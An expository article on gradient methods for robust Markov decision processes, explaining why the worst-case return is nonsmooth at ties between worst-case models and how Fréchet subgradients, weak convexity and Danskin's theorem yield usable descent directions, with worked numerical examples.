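# Gradient methods for the worst-case return in robust reinforcement learning: nonsmoothness, weak convexity and Moreau envelopes

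## The robust policy problem and the case for gradients

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent should choose actions over many steps to keep its total cost low. Its standard theory describes the environment by one model, a table of probabilities for what happens next after each action. People rarely know these probabilities exactly, and estimates from limited data are partly wrong. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that suits the wrong model can do badly in the real environment. Robust reinforcement learning replaces the single model with a set of plausible ones and looks for the policy whose worst-case cost over the set is lowest. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the formal version, the robust Markov decision process, to the 1970s and describes it as an active field since the mid-2000s.

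Dynamic programming and gradient methods are the two broad ways to solve the problem. Dynamic programming computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. It generally requires a set of models in which the model at each state can vary independently of the models at other states. Gradient methods start from some policy and repeatedly make small changes to it in a direction that lowers the cost. They need much weaker assumptions about the set, but it is harder to prove that they end at a good policy.

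### Cost and gradient under one model

A Markov decision process consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a cost c(s,a) between 0 and 1 for taking action a in state s, and a model P, where P(s′|s,a) is the probability that state s′ comes next. The process starts in a state drawn from the initial distribution μ. A memoryless policy π depends only on the current state. It is a table with one row per state and one column per action. The entry π(a|s) is the probability of choosing a in s, so each row sums to one. Π is the set of all such tables.

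The cost of a policy under model P is the expected discounted sum

J_P(π) = E[ c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later costs. At γ = 0.9 a cost ten steps ahead counts for about a third of the same cost now. Two further functions break this number down. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted cost of starting in s and following π. The action-value function Q(s,a) is the expected discounted cost of taking a first and following π afterwards. The Bellman equations tie them together:

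Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′), and V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s,a).

For a fixed policy and model these are linear equations, and a computer can solve them directly.

The last ingredient is the discounted visit frequency d(s), which is 1−γ times the sum over all times t of γᵗ times the probability of being in s at time t. The factor 1−γ makes the frequencies sum to one, so d(s)/(1−γ) is a discounted count of visits to s. With it, the slope of the cost in each entry of the policy table has a short formula, the policy gradient, which Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, state in the same cost convention:

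∂J_P(π)/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s,a) / (1−γ).

An action's probability matters in proportion to how often the agent has occasion to use it, times what it costs from there on.

We can check the formula on a three-state example from Grand-Clément's notes, with his rewards turned into costs. From the start state s₀, action a₁ leads to a good state G with probability p and otherwise to a bad state B. Action a₂ swaps the two probabilities. Both G and B lead straight back to s₀, and the only cost is 1 for each visit to B. Let p = 0, so that a₁ always leads to B, and let x be the probability of choosing a₁. The expected cost is x at times 1, 3, 5 and so on, for a discounted total of γx/(1−γ²). At γ = 0.9, the slope in x is 4.74. The formula gives the same value, because the discounted count of visits to s₀ is 1/(1−γ²) ≈ 5.26 and choosing a₁ instead of a₂ adds γ = 0.9 to the cost per visit, so their product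 is 4.74.

### The shape of the cost, and how to descend it

A function is convex if its value at any mixture of two points is at most the same mixture of its values there. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global one, which makes convex functions easier to optimise. J_P is not convex in the policy, because the probabilities of choices made at different times multiply. Grand-Clément gives a five-state example. From the start, a₁ leads to state 1 and a₂ to state 2. In state 1 the agent must play a₁ again to reach safety, and in state 2 it must play a₂ again. Any mismatch leads to a trap, where we can assume a cost of 1 per step for ever. "Always a₁" and "always a₂" both have zero cost. The policy halfway between them falls into the trap half the time, and its expected discounted cost is 4.05 at γ = 0.9.

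The cost under one model does behave well in other respects. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its value changes by at most L times the distance moved, and ℓ-smooth if its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance moved. J_P is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and discounting keeps the denominator away from zero, so it has no jumps, corners or vertical cliffs. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, give constants that hold for every model at once. With |A| actions,

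L = √|A| / (1−γ)² and ℓ = 2γ|A| / (1−γ)³.

These are upper bounds, and they grow quickly as γ approaches 1. With two actions and γ = 0.9, L ≈ 141 and ℓ = 3,600. At γ = 0.99, ℓ is nearly four million.

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple η of the gradient from the current policy. The result is usually not a policy. Costs are never negative, so the gradient entries aren't either, and a raw step can only lower probabilities or leave them unchanged. Projection fixes this by moving to the nearest point of Π in Euclidean distance. Suppose a state has two actions with probability 0.5 each, the gradient entries are 8 and 4, and η = 0.1. The raw step gives −0.3 and 0.1, and the nearest valid pair is 0.3 and 0.7, which shifts probability to the lower-cost action. Wang and colleagues point out that the projection splits into a separate small problem for each state, so it takes little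 computation even for large tables.

Although J_P is not convex, this procedure does not get stuck under a single model, given enough coverage. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that, for policies written as tables, a small enough gradient in the feasible directions implies a nearly optimal policy, provided that the policy's visits adequately cover the states that some optimal policy visits. A start distribution μ that gives every state some probability ensures this coverage. The result inspired Wang and colleagues' analysis of the robust problem.

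### From one model to a set of models

Suppose that 14 of 20 recorded uses of a₁ ended in G. The natural estimate of p is 0.7, but 0.5 is hardly out of the question. An uncertainty set 𝒫 collects the models that remain plausible. One common recipe takes the estimated probabilities and allows each to be off by at most some ε, with a wider margin where there are fewer observations. Costs can be uncertain too, in which case a member of the set is a pair of a cost function and a table of transition probabilities. The robust problem is then

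minimise over π in Π: Φ(π) = max over P in 𝒫 of J_P(π).

Φ(π) is the worst-case return of π. It is as if an adversary sees the policy, picks the model in 𝒫 that gives it the lowest return, and cannot change the model afterward. If 𝒫 is compact (closed and bounded), a worst-case model always exists, though there may be several.

This pessimism gives the user a guarantee. If the procedure that builds 𝒫 from data produces a set that contains the true model 95% of the time, then at least 95% of the time the optimal robust policy's true cost is no higher than its computed worst-case return.

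### Rectangular sets and general ones

The difficulty of the problem depends mostly on how freely the adversary can combine choices. In an sa-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the next-state distribution separately for every state and action; formally, 𝒫 is a Cartesian product of sets 𝒫_{s,a}. In the three-state example, if a₁ reaches G with probability p and a₂ reaches it with probability q, each anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8, the adversary sets both to 0.4, whatever the agent does. Much of the theory and many of the applications use sets of this kind, according to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). They are convenient but can be too pessimistic, because they allow the worst case for every state and action at once.

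An s-rectangular set is a product over states only, so the adversary may have to trade one action off against another in the same state. In the original three-state example, a₁ reaches G with probability p and a₂ with probability 1−p, so making one action worse makes the other better. The agent can exploit this by randomising. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

The r-rectangular sets link different states. Here every transition is a known mixture of r unknown distributions,

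P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a) w₁(s′) + … + φ_r(s,a) w_r(s′),

where the weights φ are fixed and the adversary picks each factor wᵢ from its own set. In the smallest case, r = 1, every state and action leads to the same unknown distribution: with two states, say, the next state is the first one with probability p no matter where the agent is or what it does. A change in p alters every row of the model together. With one factor per state-action pair the definition reduces to sa-rectangularity, but Kitamura and colleagues note that neither the s-rectangular nor the r-rectangular family contains the other.

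A general set has none of this structure. For example, an agent might start in state 1 or state 2 with equal chance and move to a costly state with probability p from state 1 and 1−p from state 2, where p is the same unknown number in both. Another general set is a short list of complete models, {P₁, P₂}, such as two simulators that differ in many states at once.

### What dynamic programming does, and where it stops

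For an sa-rectangular set, robust dynamic programming starts from any guess V and repeatedly replaces it, in every state, by

min over a of [ c(s,a) + γ · max over P(·|s,a) in 𝒫_{s,a} of Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ].

Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, so at γ = 0.9, 66 sweeps reduce it by a factor of at least 1,000. The minimising actions at the end form an optimal policy, which need not randomise. With an s-rectangular set, the step in each state is harder because it chooses action probabilities to minimise a maximum over that state's transitions, and the best policy may have to randomise. In a two-state example from Grand-Clément, the optimal probability of the first action is √3 − 1, about 0.73. For r-rectangular sets, the method works when costs do not depend on the next state, as with c(s,a) here. When costs do depend on the next state, even evaluating a policy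 can be intractable, including when r = 1.

All of this requires that the worst choices the recursion finds in each state together form a single model in the set. In the example with a shared p they do not. The agent reaches the costly state with probability one half, whatever p is. A recursion that maximises separately in each state takes p = 1 in state 1 and p = 0 in state 2, so it computes a probability of one. It has solved the problem for a larger set that includes models nobody thought plausible. Grand-Clément proves more generally that, if costs may depend on the next state, the robust recursion gives the right answer for every choice of costs, start distribution and discount factor only if the convex hull of the set (the set together with all mixtures of its members) is s-rectangular.

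When 𝒫 is compact, convex and s-rectangular, some memoryless policy is as good as any policy with memory. Otherwise memory can help. Take the three-state example with two models, p = 0 and p = 1. The best memoryless policy tosses a fair coin at every visit to s₀ and has a worst-case return of 2.37 at γ = 0.9. An agent with memory can toss the coin once and learn the model from whether it reaches G or B, which lowers the worst-case return to 0.45. If the set also contains every p in between, this advantage disappears, because the adversary can choose p = ½ and the agent then learns nothing from what it observes. The gradient methods discussed here, like any algorithm that searches Π, can at best find the best memoryless policy, which for a general set may be much worse than the best policy with memory.

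### Why use gradients

The simplest reason to use gradient methods is that they can handle uncertainty sets that dynamic programming cannot. For the set {P₁, P₂}, one can solve the current policy's Bellman equations under each model, find which model gives the worse return, and compute the policy gradient under that model. This calculation does not require the set to have a product structure. Kitamura and colleagues give finite sets like this as a case where descent applies and dynamic programming generally does not, and the policy updates of Wang and colleagues likewise require only that 𝒫 be compact.

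The other reason to use gradients is that many problems are too large for dynamic programming. Even with one known model, a full sweep takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. With a million states, that is a trillion operations per action. In large problems, practitioners replace the table of action probabilities with a function that has far fewer adjustable parameters, often a neural network. The chain rule converts the policy gradient into a gradient with respect to those parameters, and sampled trajectories can replace exact visit frequencies. Many standard algorithms already work this way, so a robust version could reuse many of their components. However, most convergence theorems for the robust problem concern the full table and do not cover neural networks.

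Gradient methods do not remove the problem's computational hardness. For general uncertainty sets, finding the worst-case model can be NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case). Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be NP-hard, even when the worst-case model is easy to find.

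## Where the gradient is missing, and why plain gradient descent fails there

Under a single model, the cost has a gradient at every policy. The worst-case return is the maximum of several such costs, so it can have a corner where two of them cross. A problem with one state and two models shows the corner and its effect on gradient descent.

### Two buttons and two models

At each step, an agent presses one of two buttons. One ends the episode at a cost of 1. The other has zero cost and leaves the agent in the same state. The first button ends the episode in model 1 and the second does in model 2, but the agent does not know which model it is in. A memoryless policy is a single number x, the probability of pressing the first button at each step. Let γ = 0.9.

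Under model 1, the agent presses the costly button with probability x and pays 1. Otherwise it faces the same situation one step later, when every cost counts for 0.9 as much. So

J₁(x) = x + 0.9(1−x) J₁(x), which gives J₁(x) = x / (0.1 + 0.9x).

Model 2 swaps the buttons, so J₂(x) = J₁(1−x) = (1−x) / (1 − 0.9x). Since J₁(x) = x / (0.1 + 0.9x) increases with x, the worse model is the one whose costly button the agent presses more often. The worst-case return Φ(x) is therefore J₁(x) for x ≥ ½ and J₂(x) for x < ½. It is lowest at x = ½, where both models give 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.909.

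The slope of J₁ is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9x)², which equals +0.331 at x = ½. By symmetry, the slope of J₂ there is −0.331. As x increases past ½, the slope of Φ jumps from −0.331 to +0.331, so Φ has no gradient at ½. That point is also the best memoryless policy, though an agent with memory could again do better.

Kitamura and colleagues analyse nearly the same problem. In their version, the bad action leads to a trap that costs 1 per step for ever, so only the transitions are uncertain. This change multiplies every cost by γ/(1−γ), which is 9 here, and leaves the corner at ½.

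### A run that never settles

The obvious method finds the worse model at the current x, computes the slope Φ′(x) under that model, and replaces x with x − 0.5Φ′(x). On the policy table, this is projected gradient descent with step size η = 1, because projecting the two entries back onto valid probabilities moves x by η/2 times the slope. The run below starts from x = 0.6.

| Step | x | Worse model | Slope of Φ | Φ(x) |
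|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 1 | +0.244 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 0.478 | 2 | −0.308 | 0.916 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 1 | +0.224 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 0.520 | 1 | +0.310 | 0.916 |
| 4 | 0.365 | 2 | −0.222 | 0.946 |
| 5 | 0.476 | 2 | −0.306 | 0.917 |

After four steps the worst-case return is higher than at the start. More steps do not help, because the slope does not shrink near the minimum. On a smooth function such as (x−½)², the slope is 2(x−½), which falls to zero at the minimum, and each step with a constant step size of 0.1 removes a fifth of the remaining distance. Here the slope grows from 0.1 at x = 1 to 0.331 just above ½, so the steps get longer near the minimum, where they need to be short. Even a run that starts at the optimum leaves it. If the program breaks the tie in favour of model 1, the next policy is x = 0.335, with a worst-case return of 0.952. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) illustrates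 the same contrast for optimisation in general, with a constant step size converging on a smooth function and oscillating on a nonsmooth one.

A smaller constant step reduces the oscillation but does not end it; x settles only if the steps shrink over time. Once the distance from x to ½ is at most 0.331 times the step size, it stays within that bound. With a step of 0.5, x can range between 0.335 and 0.665. With a step of 0.05, it stays between 0.483 and 0.517, where the worst-case return is at most 0.914, but it approaches that range about ten times more slowly.

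The usual test of stopping when the gradient becomes small also fails, because the slope of Φ is at least 0.1 in size wherever it exists. A large gradient in this problem doesn't indicate how far the policy is from the best one.

Step 4 shows how a single update can fail. At x = 0.520 the cost is 0.916 under model 1 and 0.902 under model 2, so the method follows the gradient for model 1 and lowers x to 0.365. This reduces the cost under model 1 to 0.852 but raises the cost under model 2 to 0.946, and the adversary switches to model 2. The gradient was correct for model 1, but the two costs cross after x has moved by only 0.02, and the step moved it by 0.155.

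### Ties between worst-case models

The same thing happens with any finite set of models. If one model is strictly the worst at a policy, it remains the worst at all sufficiently close policies, because costs vary continuously. Near that policy, Φ equals the cost under that model and has the same gradient. If several models tie for the worst and their gradients differ, Φ has no gradient there. A differentiable function that rises in one direction must fall at the same rate in the opposite direction. This need not hold at a tie, because a different model can be the worst on each side. In the button problem, Φ rises at a rate of 0.331 in both directions from the tie.

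A tie does no harm if the tied models have the same gradient, as when they differ only in a state that the agent can never reach. Their gradients may also differ, as long as the difference doesn't affect the slope of the return along any valid change of policy. For example, adding the same number to every gradient entry for one state leaves these slopes unchanged, because the action probabilities in that state must still sum to one.

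Minimising a maximum leads a method towards ties. Suppose that an optimal robust policy has a single worst-case model P, in a finite set. Then Φ and J_P coincide nearby, so the policy is a local minimum of J_P. Under one model, with a start distribution that covers every state, a local minimum is a global one, so the policy is also optimal for P on its own. Therefore, whenever the best robust policy is not optimal for any single model in the set, it must sit at a tie. This happens in the button problem, where x = 0 is optimal for model 1, x = 1 is optimal for model 2, and the robust answer is optimal for neither. The pattern is also well known in optimisation outside reinforcement learning. *A Gradient Sampling method based on Ideal direction* (2019) describes the field's main difficulty as the fact that nonsmooth functions generally lack a gradient at their stationary points.

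Making the set of models convex does not necessarily remove the corner. Suppose the first button is the costly one with probability θ at each press, independently of earlier presses, and the adversary can choose any θ between 0 and 1. This set is convex, but the adversary still chooses θ = 1 when x > ½ and θ = 0 when x < ½, so Φ is unchanged. At x = ½ every θ is a worst case, and the slopes of these tied models take every value from −0.331 to +0.331.

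Ties also occur with rectangular sets. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, study sa-rectangular "contamination" sets, in which the adversary can redirect a fixed fraction R of every transition to any state. It chooses the state with the highest expected cost, so the objective can have a corner at policies where two states tie for the highest.

Such a tie can be fairly harmless. Suppose that the adversary sends the agent to room A or room B, and that the agent then takes an action costing 1 with probability u in A and v in B, after which the episode ends. The worst-case return is 0.9 times the larger of u and v, so it has no gradient where u = v. But lowering the cost in one room never raises it in the other, so gradient descent still makes progress, though it may alternate between the rooms. In the button example, every change that helps under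 one model hurts under the other. Kitamura and colleagues identify such conflicts between worst-case models as the source of the more serious failures of gradient methods on Φ.

### Why "almost everywhere" is not enough

The run above never landed on ½, where Φ has no gradient, so it could compute a gradient at every step. Wang and colleagues' statement that gradient descent on Φ is in general not possible, because Φ is not differentiable, is therefore too strong if taken literally.

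Li, Lan and Zhao (2022), in *First-order Policy Optimization for Robust Markov Decision Process*, prove that for sa-rectangular sets the worst-case return is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the policies without a gradient have zero volume in the space of policies. Volume can't be measured in the space of all tables, because each row of a policy table sums to one. The set of all policies therefore has zero volume in that space, and the claim would be true of any set of policies. The proof instead describes each state by |A|−1 free numbers rather than |A| and measures volume in those coordinates. Φ is Lipschitz in them, and by Rademacher's theorem a Lipschitz function can lack a gradient only on a set of zero volume. This last step doesn't require rectangularity and applies to every compact set of models, since the Lipschitz constant L from Wang and colleagues holds for all of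 them. Wang and Zou prove a similar statement for contamination sets that also covers policies with adjustable parameters, including suitably smooth neural networks.

A randomly chosen policy therefore has a gradient with probability one. In practice a program can hardly detect an exact tie, and *Multi-fidelity robust controller design with gradient sampling* (2022) considers it reasonable to ignore ties and differentiate whichever function is largest. The paper also warns that gradients computed this way may vary greatly between neighbouring points. Gradient descent can fail despite the theorem, because a gradient describes the function only up to the nearest tie, and near a good robust policy that tie may be much less than one step away.

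One might hope to fix this by choosing each step with care. An exact line search moves along the negative gradient to the point where the function is lowest. In the button problem it works, because with only one number to adjust the search stops at x = ½. With two numbers it can get stuck. Suppose that the episode starts at the buttons half of the time, and otherwise at a desk where the agent chooses between a free action and one that costs 0.1, after which the episode ends. If v is the probability of the costly action at the desk, the worst-case return is

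½ max(J₁(x), J₂(x)) + 0.05v.

Both models agree about the desk, and v should obviously be zero.

Gradient descent with a line search starts at x = 0.6 and v = 1, where the gradient is 0.122 in x and 0.05 in v, so it lowers x about two and a half times as fast as v. At the corner, where x = 0.5 and v = 0.959, the two worst-case models have gradients (0.165, 0.05) and (−0.165, 0.05). A step against either gradient raises the cost at the buttons under the other model about eleven times as fast as it lowers the cost at the desk. The line search therefore returns a step of length zero, and the method stops at a worst-case return of 0.502, although lowering v alone would reduce it to 0.455. Constant steps of 0.5 do better here. They keep overshooting in x, but each lowers v by 0.025, so v reaches zero after 40 steps.

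Gradient descent with a line search can fail even if no iterate lands on a corner. In an example Wolfe published in 1975, gradient descent with exact line search converges to a point that is not optimal, and the gradient exists at every iterate but not at the limit. According to *Analysis of the Gradient Method with an Armijo-Wolfe Line Search* (2017), the failure persists when the starting point changes slightly, so it does not depend on an unlucky start. *Multi-fidelity robust controller design with gradient sampling* describes convergence to a non-optimal point of this kind as the typical outcome of steepest descent with a line search on nonsmooth problems.

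In the stuck example, a step against the average of the two gradients, (0, 0.05), makes progress by lowering v without changing x. Gradient sampling methods find such combinations without identifying the tied models. They compute gradients at random points near the current one and combine them into a direction. As *Gradient Sampling Methods for Nonsmooth Optimization* (2018) explains, each random point has a gradient with probability one, because the function is differentiable almost everywhere. Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2025), in *Gradient sampling algorithm for subsmooth functions*, extend the approach to a maximum over a continuous family of functions, which is the form Φ takes for an infinite set of models, and prove convergence to a stationary point from any start. In robust reinforcement learning, gradient sampling would take a lot of computation, since every sampled gradient requires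 finding a worst-case model again. Working with the full set of subgradients at the tie takes less computation.

### When no gradient is missing

Some robust problems have no such points. Li and colleagues show, again for sa-rectangular sets, that Φ is differentiable at every policy that gives all actions some probability, provided the worst-case model is unique at each of those policies. How easily a set can meet this condition depends on whether it is finite.

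Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that if a finite set of models has only one worst-case model for each policy, then that model is the same for all policies. The user could then discard the other models and solve an ordinary problem. To see why the result holds for two models, suppose that the first is worse at one policy and the second at another. As we move gradually from one policy to the other, the difference between the models' costs changes continuously and switches sign, so at some point it is zero and the models tie. The proof for more than two models also relies on this continuity. Any finite set in which the worst model depends on the policy therefore has ties.

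An infinite set can avoid them, because its worst-case model can slide gradually as the policy changes instead of jumping. Return to the buttons, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the first and second button end the episode at cost 1 when pressed. Suppose that the adversary can choose any pair (q₁, q₂) in a disc of radius ½ around (½, ½). The chance that a press ends the episode is xq₁ + (1−x)q₂, and its largest value over the disc is

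½ + ½√(x² + (1−x)²).

Exactly one point on the edge of the disc attains this value, and it moves smoothly along the edge as x changes. The worst-case return now has a gradient at every x, and that gradient shrinks to zero as x approaches ½. With the earlier sets, the worst-case return had a corner at x = ½ because the adversary was choosing between two end points.

Li and colleagues show that, for sa-rectangular sets, the worst-case model is unique if the possible next-state distributions for each state and action form a rounded region, such as an ellipsoid within the space of distributions, and the states differ in expected cost. Sets with flat faces or sharp vertices, including the common choice that allows each probability to be off by at most ε, do not meet this condition. For sets without rectangular structure, Li points out that even checking uniqueness at every policy would be hard,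 because there are no dynamic programming equations to characterise the worst case. A user can also force uniqueness by penalising the adversary, but this changes the objective.

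## Computing a usable direction: subgradients, Danskin's theorem and weak convexity

Where the worst-case return has no gradient, the natural substitute is a subgradient, a slope that bounds the function from below. Wang and colleagues write that because Φ is neither convex nor concave, "its subgradient does not exist either", yet they use subgradients in their definition of weak convexity a few lines later and in their convergence proof. This appears contradictory because "subgradient" has two definitions.

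### Global and local lower bounds

In convex analysis, a table of numbers g is a subgradient of Φ at π if

Φ(π′) ≥ Φ(π) + g·(π′ − π) for every policy π′,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The right-hand side describes a flat surface that touches Φ at π, and it has to stay below Φ over the whole of Π. We can call such a g a global subgradient.

The two-button problem shows how demanding this is. There Φ(x) = x/(0.1 + 0.9x) for x ≥ ½, where x is the probability of pressing the first button. At x = 0.6 the return is 0.9375 and the slope is 0.244. Because Φ is differentiable there, a line through that point with any other slope would cross the curve, so 0.244 is the only possible subgradient. But the tangent reaches 1.035 at x = 1, where Φ is 1. So Φ has no global subgradient at x = 0.6, even though it has a gradient there. The same is true at every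 x except 0, ½ and 1, because Φ is strictly concave between those points.

Global subgradients do exist at the corner. Any line through Φ(½) = 0.909 with a slope between −0.182 and 0.182 never rises above Φ from x = 0 to x = 1. So the sentence from Wang and colleagues is too strong even for global subgradients. A nonconvex function must lack them at some points but can have them at others, and at an optimal policy g = 0 is always a global subgradient.

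The Fréchet subgradient asks for much less. It has to bound Φ only near π, and only up to an error that vanishes faster than the distance:

lim inf as π′ → π of [Φ(π′) − Φ(π) − g·(π′ − π)] / ‖π′ − π‖ ≥ 0.

Where Φ has a gradient, that gradient is its only Fréchet subgradient, so the set of Fréchet subgradients at x = 0.6 is {0.244}. At x = ½ the set is the interval from −0.331 to 0.331, because Φ rises at a rate of 0.331 on both sides. The slope 0.3 is in this interval, but it is not a global subgradient, because the line through the corner with that slope starts out below Φ on the right and passes above it at about x = 0.562. Wang and colleagues use the Fréchet definition in their proofs, and from here on "subgradient" means a Fréchet subgradient unless stated otherwise.

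Li and colleagues show that the policy gradient under a worst-case model is always a Fréchet subgradient of Φ, so every policy has at least one. Let P be a worst-case model at π. At another policy π′ the adversary can still choose P, so Φ(π′) ≥ J_P(π′). Because J_P is differentiable, J_P(π′) equals J_P(π) + ∇J_P(π)·(π′ − π) up to an error that vanishes faster than the distance between π′ and π. Since J_P(π) = Φ(π), combining the inequality with this expansion shows that ∇J_P(π) meets the definition of a Fréchet subgradient. Li and colleagues state the result for sa-rectangular sets, but neither step needs rectangularity.

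So to compute a subgradient, we only need to find one worst-case model and apply the ordinary policy gradient formula to it. At x = 0.6 the worst case is model 1. The discounted count of visits to the start state is 1/0.64 = 1.5625. The expected cost is 1 after pressing the first button and 0.9 × 0.9375 = 0.844 after pressing the second. Multiplying each cost by the visit count gives the two entries of the subgradient, 1.5625 and 1.318. Raising x raises the probability of pressing the first button and lowers that of the second by the same amount, so the slope in x is the difference between the entries, 0.244 as before.

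### Weak convexity

A Fréchet subgradient describes Φ only in the immediate neighbourhood of a policy, but an algorithm takes steps of finite length. To prove anything about such steps, one needs a limit on how far Φ can drop below the flat surface that the subgradient defines. Weak convexity provides it. Kitamura and colleagues use the standard definition: Φ is ℓ-weakly convex if Φ(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖² is convex, where ‖π‖² is the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent statement, which Wang and colleagues take as their definition, is that every subgradient g at π satisfies

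Φ(π′) ≥ Φ(π) + g·(π′ − π) − (ℓ/2)‖π′ − π‖² for every policy π′.

This is the global subgradient inequality, relaxed by a term that grows with the square of the distance. If ℓ = 0, this term vanishes and Φ is convex.

The worst-case return is weakly convex because every single-model cost J_P is ℓ-smooth with the same ℓ. The proof has three steps.

1. Along the straight line from π to π′, the gradient of J_P changes by at most ℓ times the distance covered. Adding up these changes shows that J_P(π′) differs from its tangent prediction J_P(π) + ∇J_P(π)·(π′ − π) by at most (ℓ/2)‖π′ − π‖². The function (ℓ/2)‖π‖² exceeds its own tangent prediction by exactly (ℓ/2)‖π′ − π‖². The sum J_P(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖² therefore never falls below its tangents, which makes it convex.

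2. The maximum of convex functions is convex. At a mixture of two policies, each function is at most the same mixture of its values at the two ends, and hence at most the mixture of the two maxima.

3. The added term does not depend on the model, so it passes through the maximum: max over P of [J_P(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖²] = Φ(π) + (ℓ/2)‖π‖². By step 2 the left side is convex, so Φ is ℓ-weakly convex.

Nothing here restricts the shape of the uncertainty set. The argument covers two simulators as well as an sa-rectangular set.

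Weak convexity limits how sharply Φ can bend downward but not how sharply it can bend upward, so it allows corners like the one at x = ½. It rules out downward corners like the one in −|x| at zero. Adding a quadratic term cannot make −|x| convex, and −|x| has no Fréchet subgradient at zero because any line through that point rises above the function on at least one side. Minimising the cost under the most favourable model would lead to corners of this kind, because that objective is a minimum of smooth functions.

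### How large the constants are

The worst-case return Φ is Lipschitz with constant L = √|A|/(1−γ)² and weakly convex with constant ℓ = 2γ|A|/(1−γ)³, the same constants given earlier for a single model.

L comes straight out of the policy gradient formula. Costs are at most 1 per step, so Q(s,a) is at most 1/(1−γ), and each entry of the gradient is at most d(s)/(1−γ)². Squaring the entries and adding over the actions gives a factor |A|. Adding over the states gives the sum of the d(s)², which is at most 1 because the frequencies themselves sum to one. The number of states therefore drops out. To pass from J_P to Φ, take two policies π₁ and π₂ and let P₁ be a worst-case model at π₁. Then

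Φ(π₁) − Φ(π₂) ≤ J_{P₁}(π₁) − J_{P₁}(π₂) ≤ L‖π₁ − π₂‖,

because the adversary can do at least as well against π₂ as P₁ does. Swapping the policies gives the same bound in the other direction. The smoothness bound for J_P comes from *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, and the three-step proof above turns it into the weak-convexity constant of Φ.

These bounds can be extremely loose. In the two-button problem with γ = 0.9, the second derivative of Φ for x > ½ is −0.18/(0.1 + 0.9x)³. Its most negative value is −1.082, next to the corner, so the true weak-convexity constant in x is 1.082. The general formula gives ℓ = 3,600 for the policy table. A change in x changes two table entries by the same amount, which doubles the squared distance, so the equivalent bound in x is 7,200.

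Part of the gap arises because the proof includes the curvature of each model's cost at every policy, even where that model isn't the worst case. The cost under model 1 bends most sharply at x = 0, where its second derivative is −180. Model 2 is the worst case there, so this curvature doesn't affect Φ.

The gap widens as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the true constant falls to 0.154 and the bound rises to 7.9 million. This example makes the true constant somewhat low, because the episode ends after one costly press and the total cost can't exceed 1. In the version from Kitamura and colleagues, where the bad action leads to a permanently costly trap, the true constants are 9.7 at γ = 0.9 and 15.2 at γ = 0.99.

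With a loose constant, the inequality is true but uninformative. From x = 0.6, the true constant guarantees that Φ(1) is at least 1.035 − 0.087 = 0.949, which is close to the actual value of 1. The general bound guarantees only that Φ(1) is at least −575, even though Φ(1) can never be negative. Step sizes and iteration counts computed from the general ℓ are loose for the same reason.

### Danskin's theorem

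One worst-case model yields one subgradient. Danskin's theorem describes all of them:

∂Φ(π) = conv { ∇J_P(π) : P is a worst-case model at π }.

Here ∂Φ(π) is the set of subgradients at π, and conv denotes the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of a set's elements. Kitamura and colleagues prove their version under four conditions: the uncertainty set is compact, J_P(π) is jointly continuous in the policy and the model, every J_P is ℓ-smooth with the same ℓ, and for each policy the gradient varies continuously with the model.

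Their proof reuses the quadratic shift, adding (ℓ/2)‖π‖² to every J_P. The shifted costs are convex, and the worst-case models stay the same because every cost rises by the same amount. By the classical theorem for convex functions, the subgradients of the shifted maximum form the convex hull of the tables ∇J_P(π) + ℓπ for the worst-case models P. Subtracting ℓπ from both sides gives the formula for Φ.

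The classical theorem rests on a fact about directions. Move from π along some direction v, and ask how fast the worst-case return changes at the start. The answer is

Φ′(π; v) = max over worst-case models P at π of ∇J_P(π)·v.

The rate of change of Φ is at least the slope of the cost J_P for every worst-case model P at π, because Φ is at least J_P everywhere and equals it at π. For the upper bound, let P_t be a worst-case model after a step of length t. Over that step, Φ increases by no more than the cost under P_t does, because that cost was at most Φ(π) before the step. As t shrinks to zero, some sequence of the models P_t approaches a model in the uncertainty set, because the set is compact. By continuity, this limit is a worst-case model at π, so the rate is at most the slope under that model.

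It follows that no subgradient lies outside the hull. If g did, there would be a direction v in which g·v exceeds ∇J_P(π)·v for every worst-case model P. Along v, the slope g would predict a faster rise than Φ actually has, so it would fail to bound Φ from below. (The direction v may lead to tables whose rows don't sum to one, but the formula for the cost still makes sense slightly outside Π.)

In a robust Markov decision process, compactness of the set of models is the only condition to check, because J_P is a ratio of polynomials in the policy and the model, with a denominator that stays away from zero. Finite sets are always compact, and the set need not be convex. Without compactness, the formula can fail. In the button problem, this happens if the adversary picks the probability θ that the first button is the costly one but must keep θ strictly between 0 and 1. At x = 0.6 it can bring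 the cost arbitrarily close to 0.9375 but never reach it. No worst-case model exists, so the formula returns an empty set, even though the limiting cost still has slope 0.244.

Danskin's theorem still holds if a policy has infinitely many worst-case models. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets*, criticise the convergence proof of Wang and colleagues for assuming that there are only finitely many, an assumption that is hard to verify in practice. It is unnecessary for writing down a subgradient, because by Carathéodory's theorem any point in the convex hull of a set in n dimensions is a weighted average of at most n + 1 points of the set.

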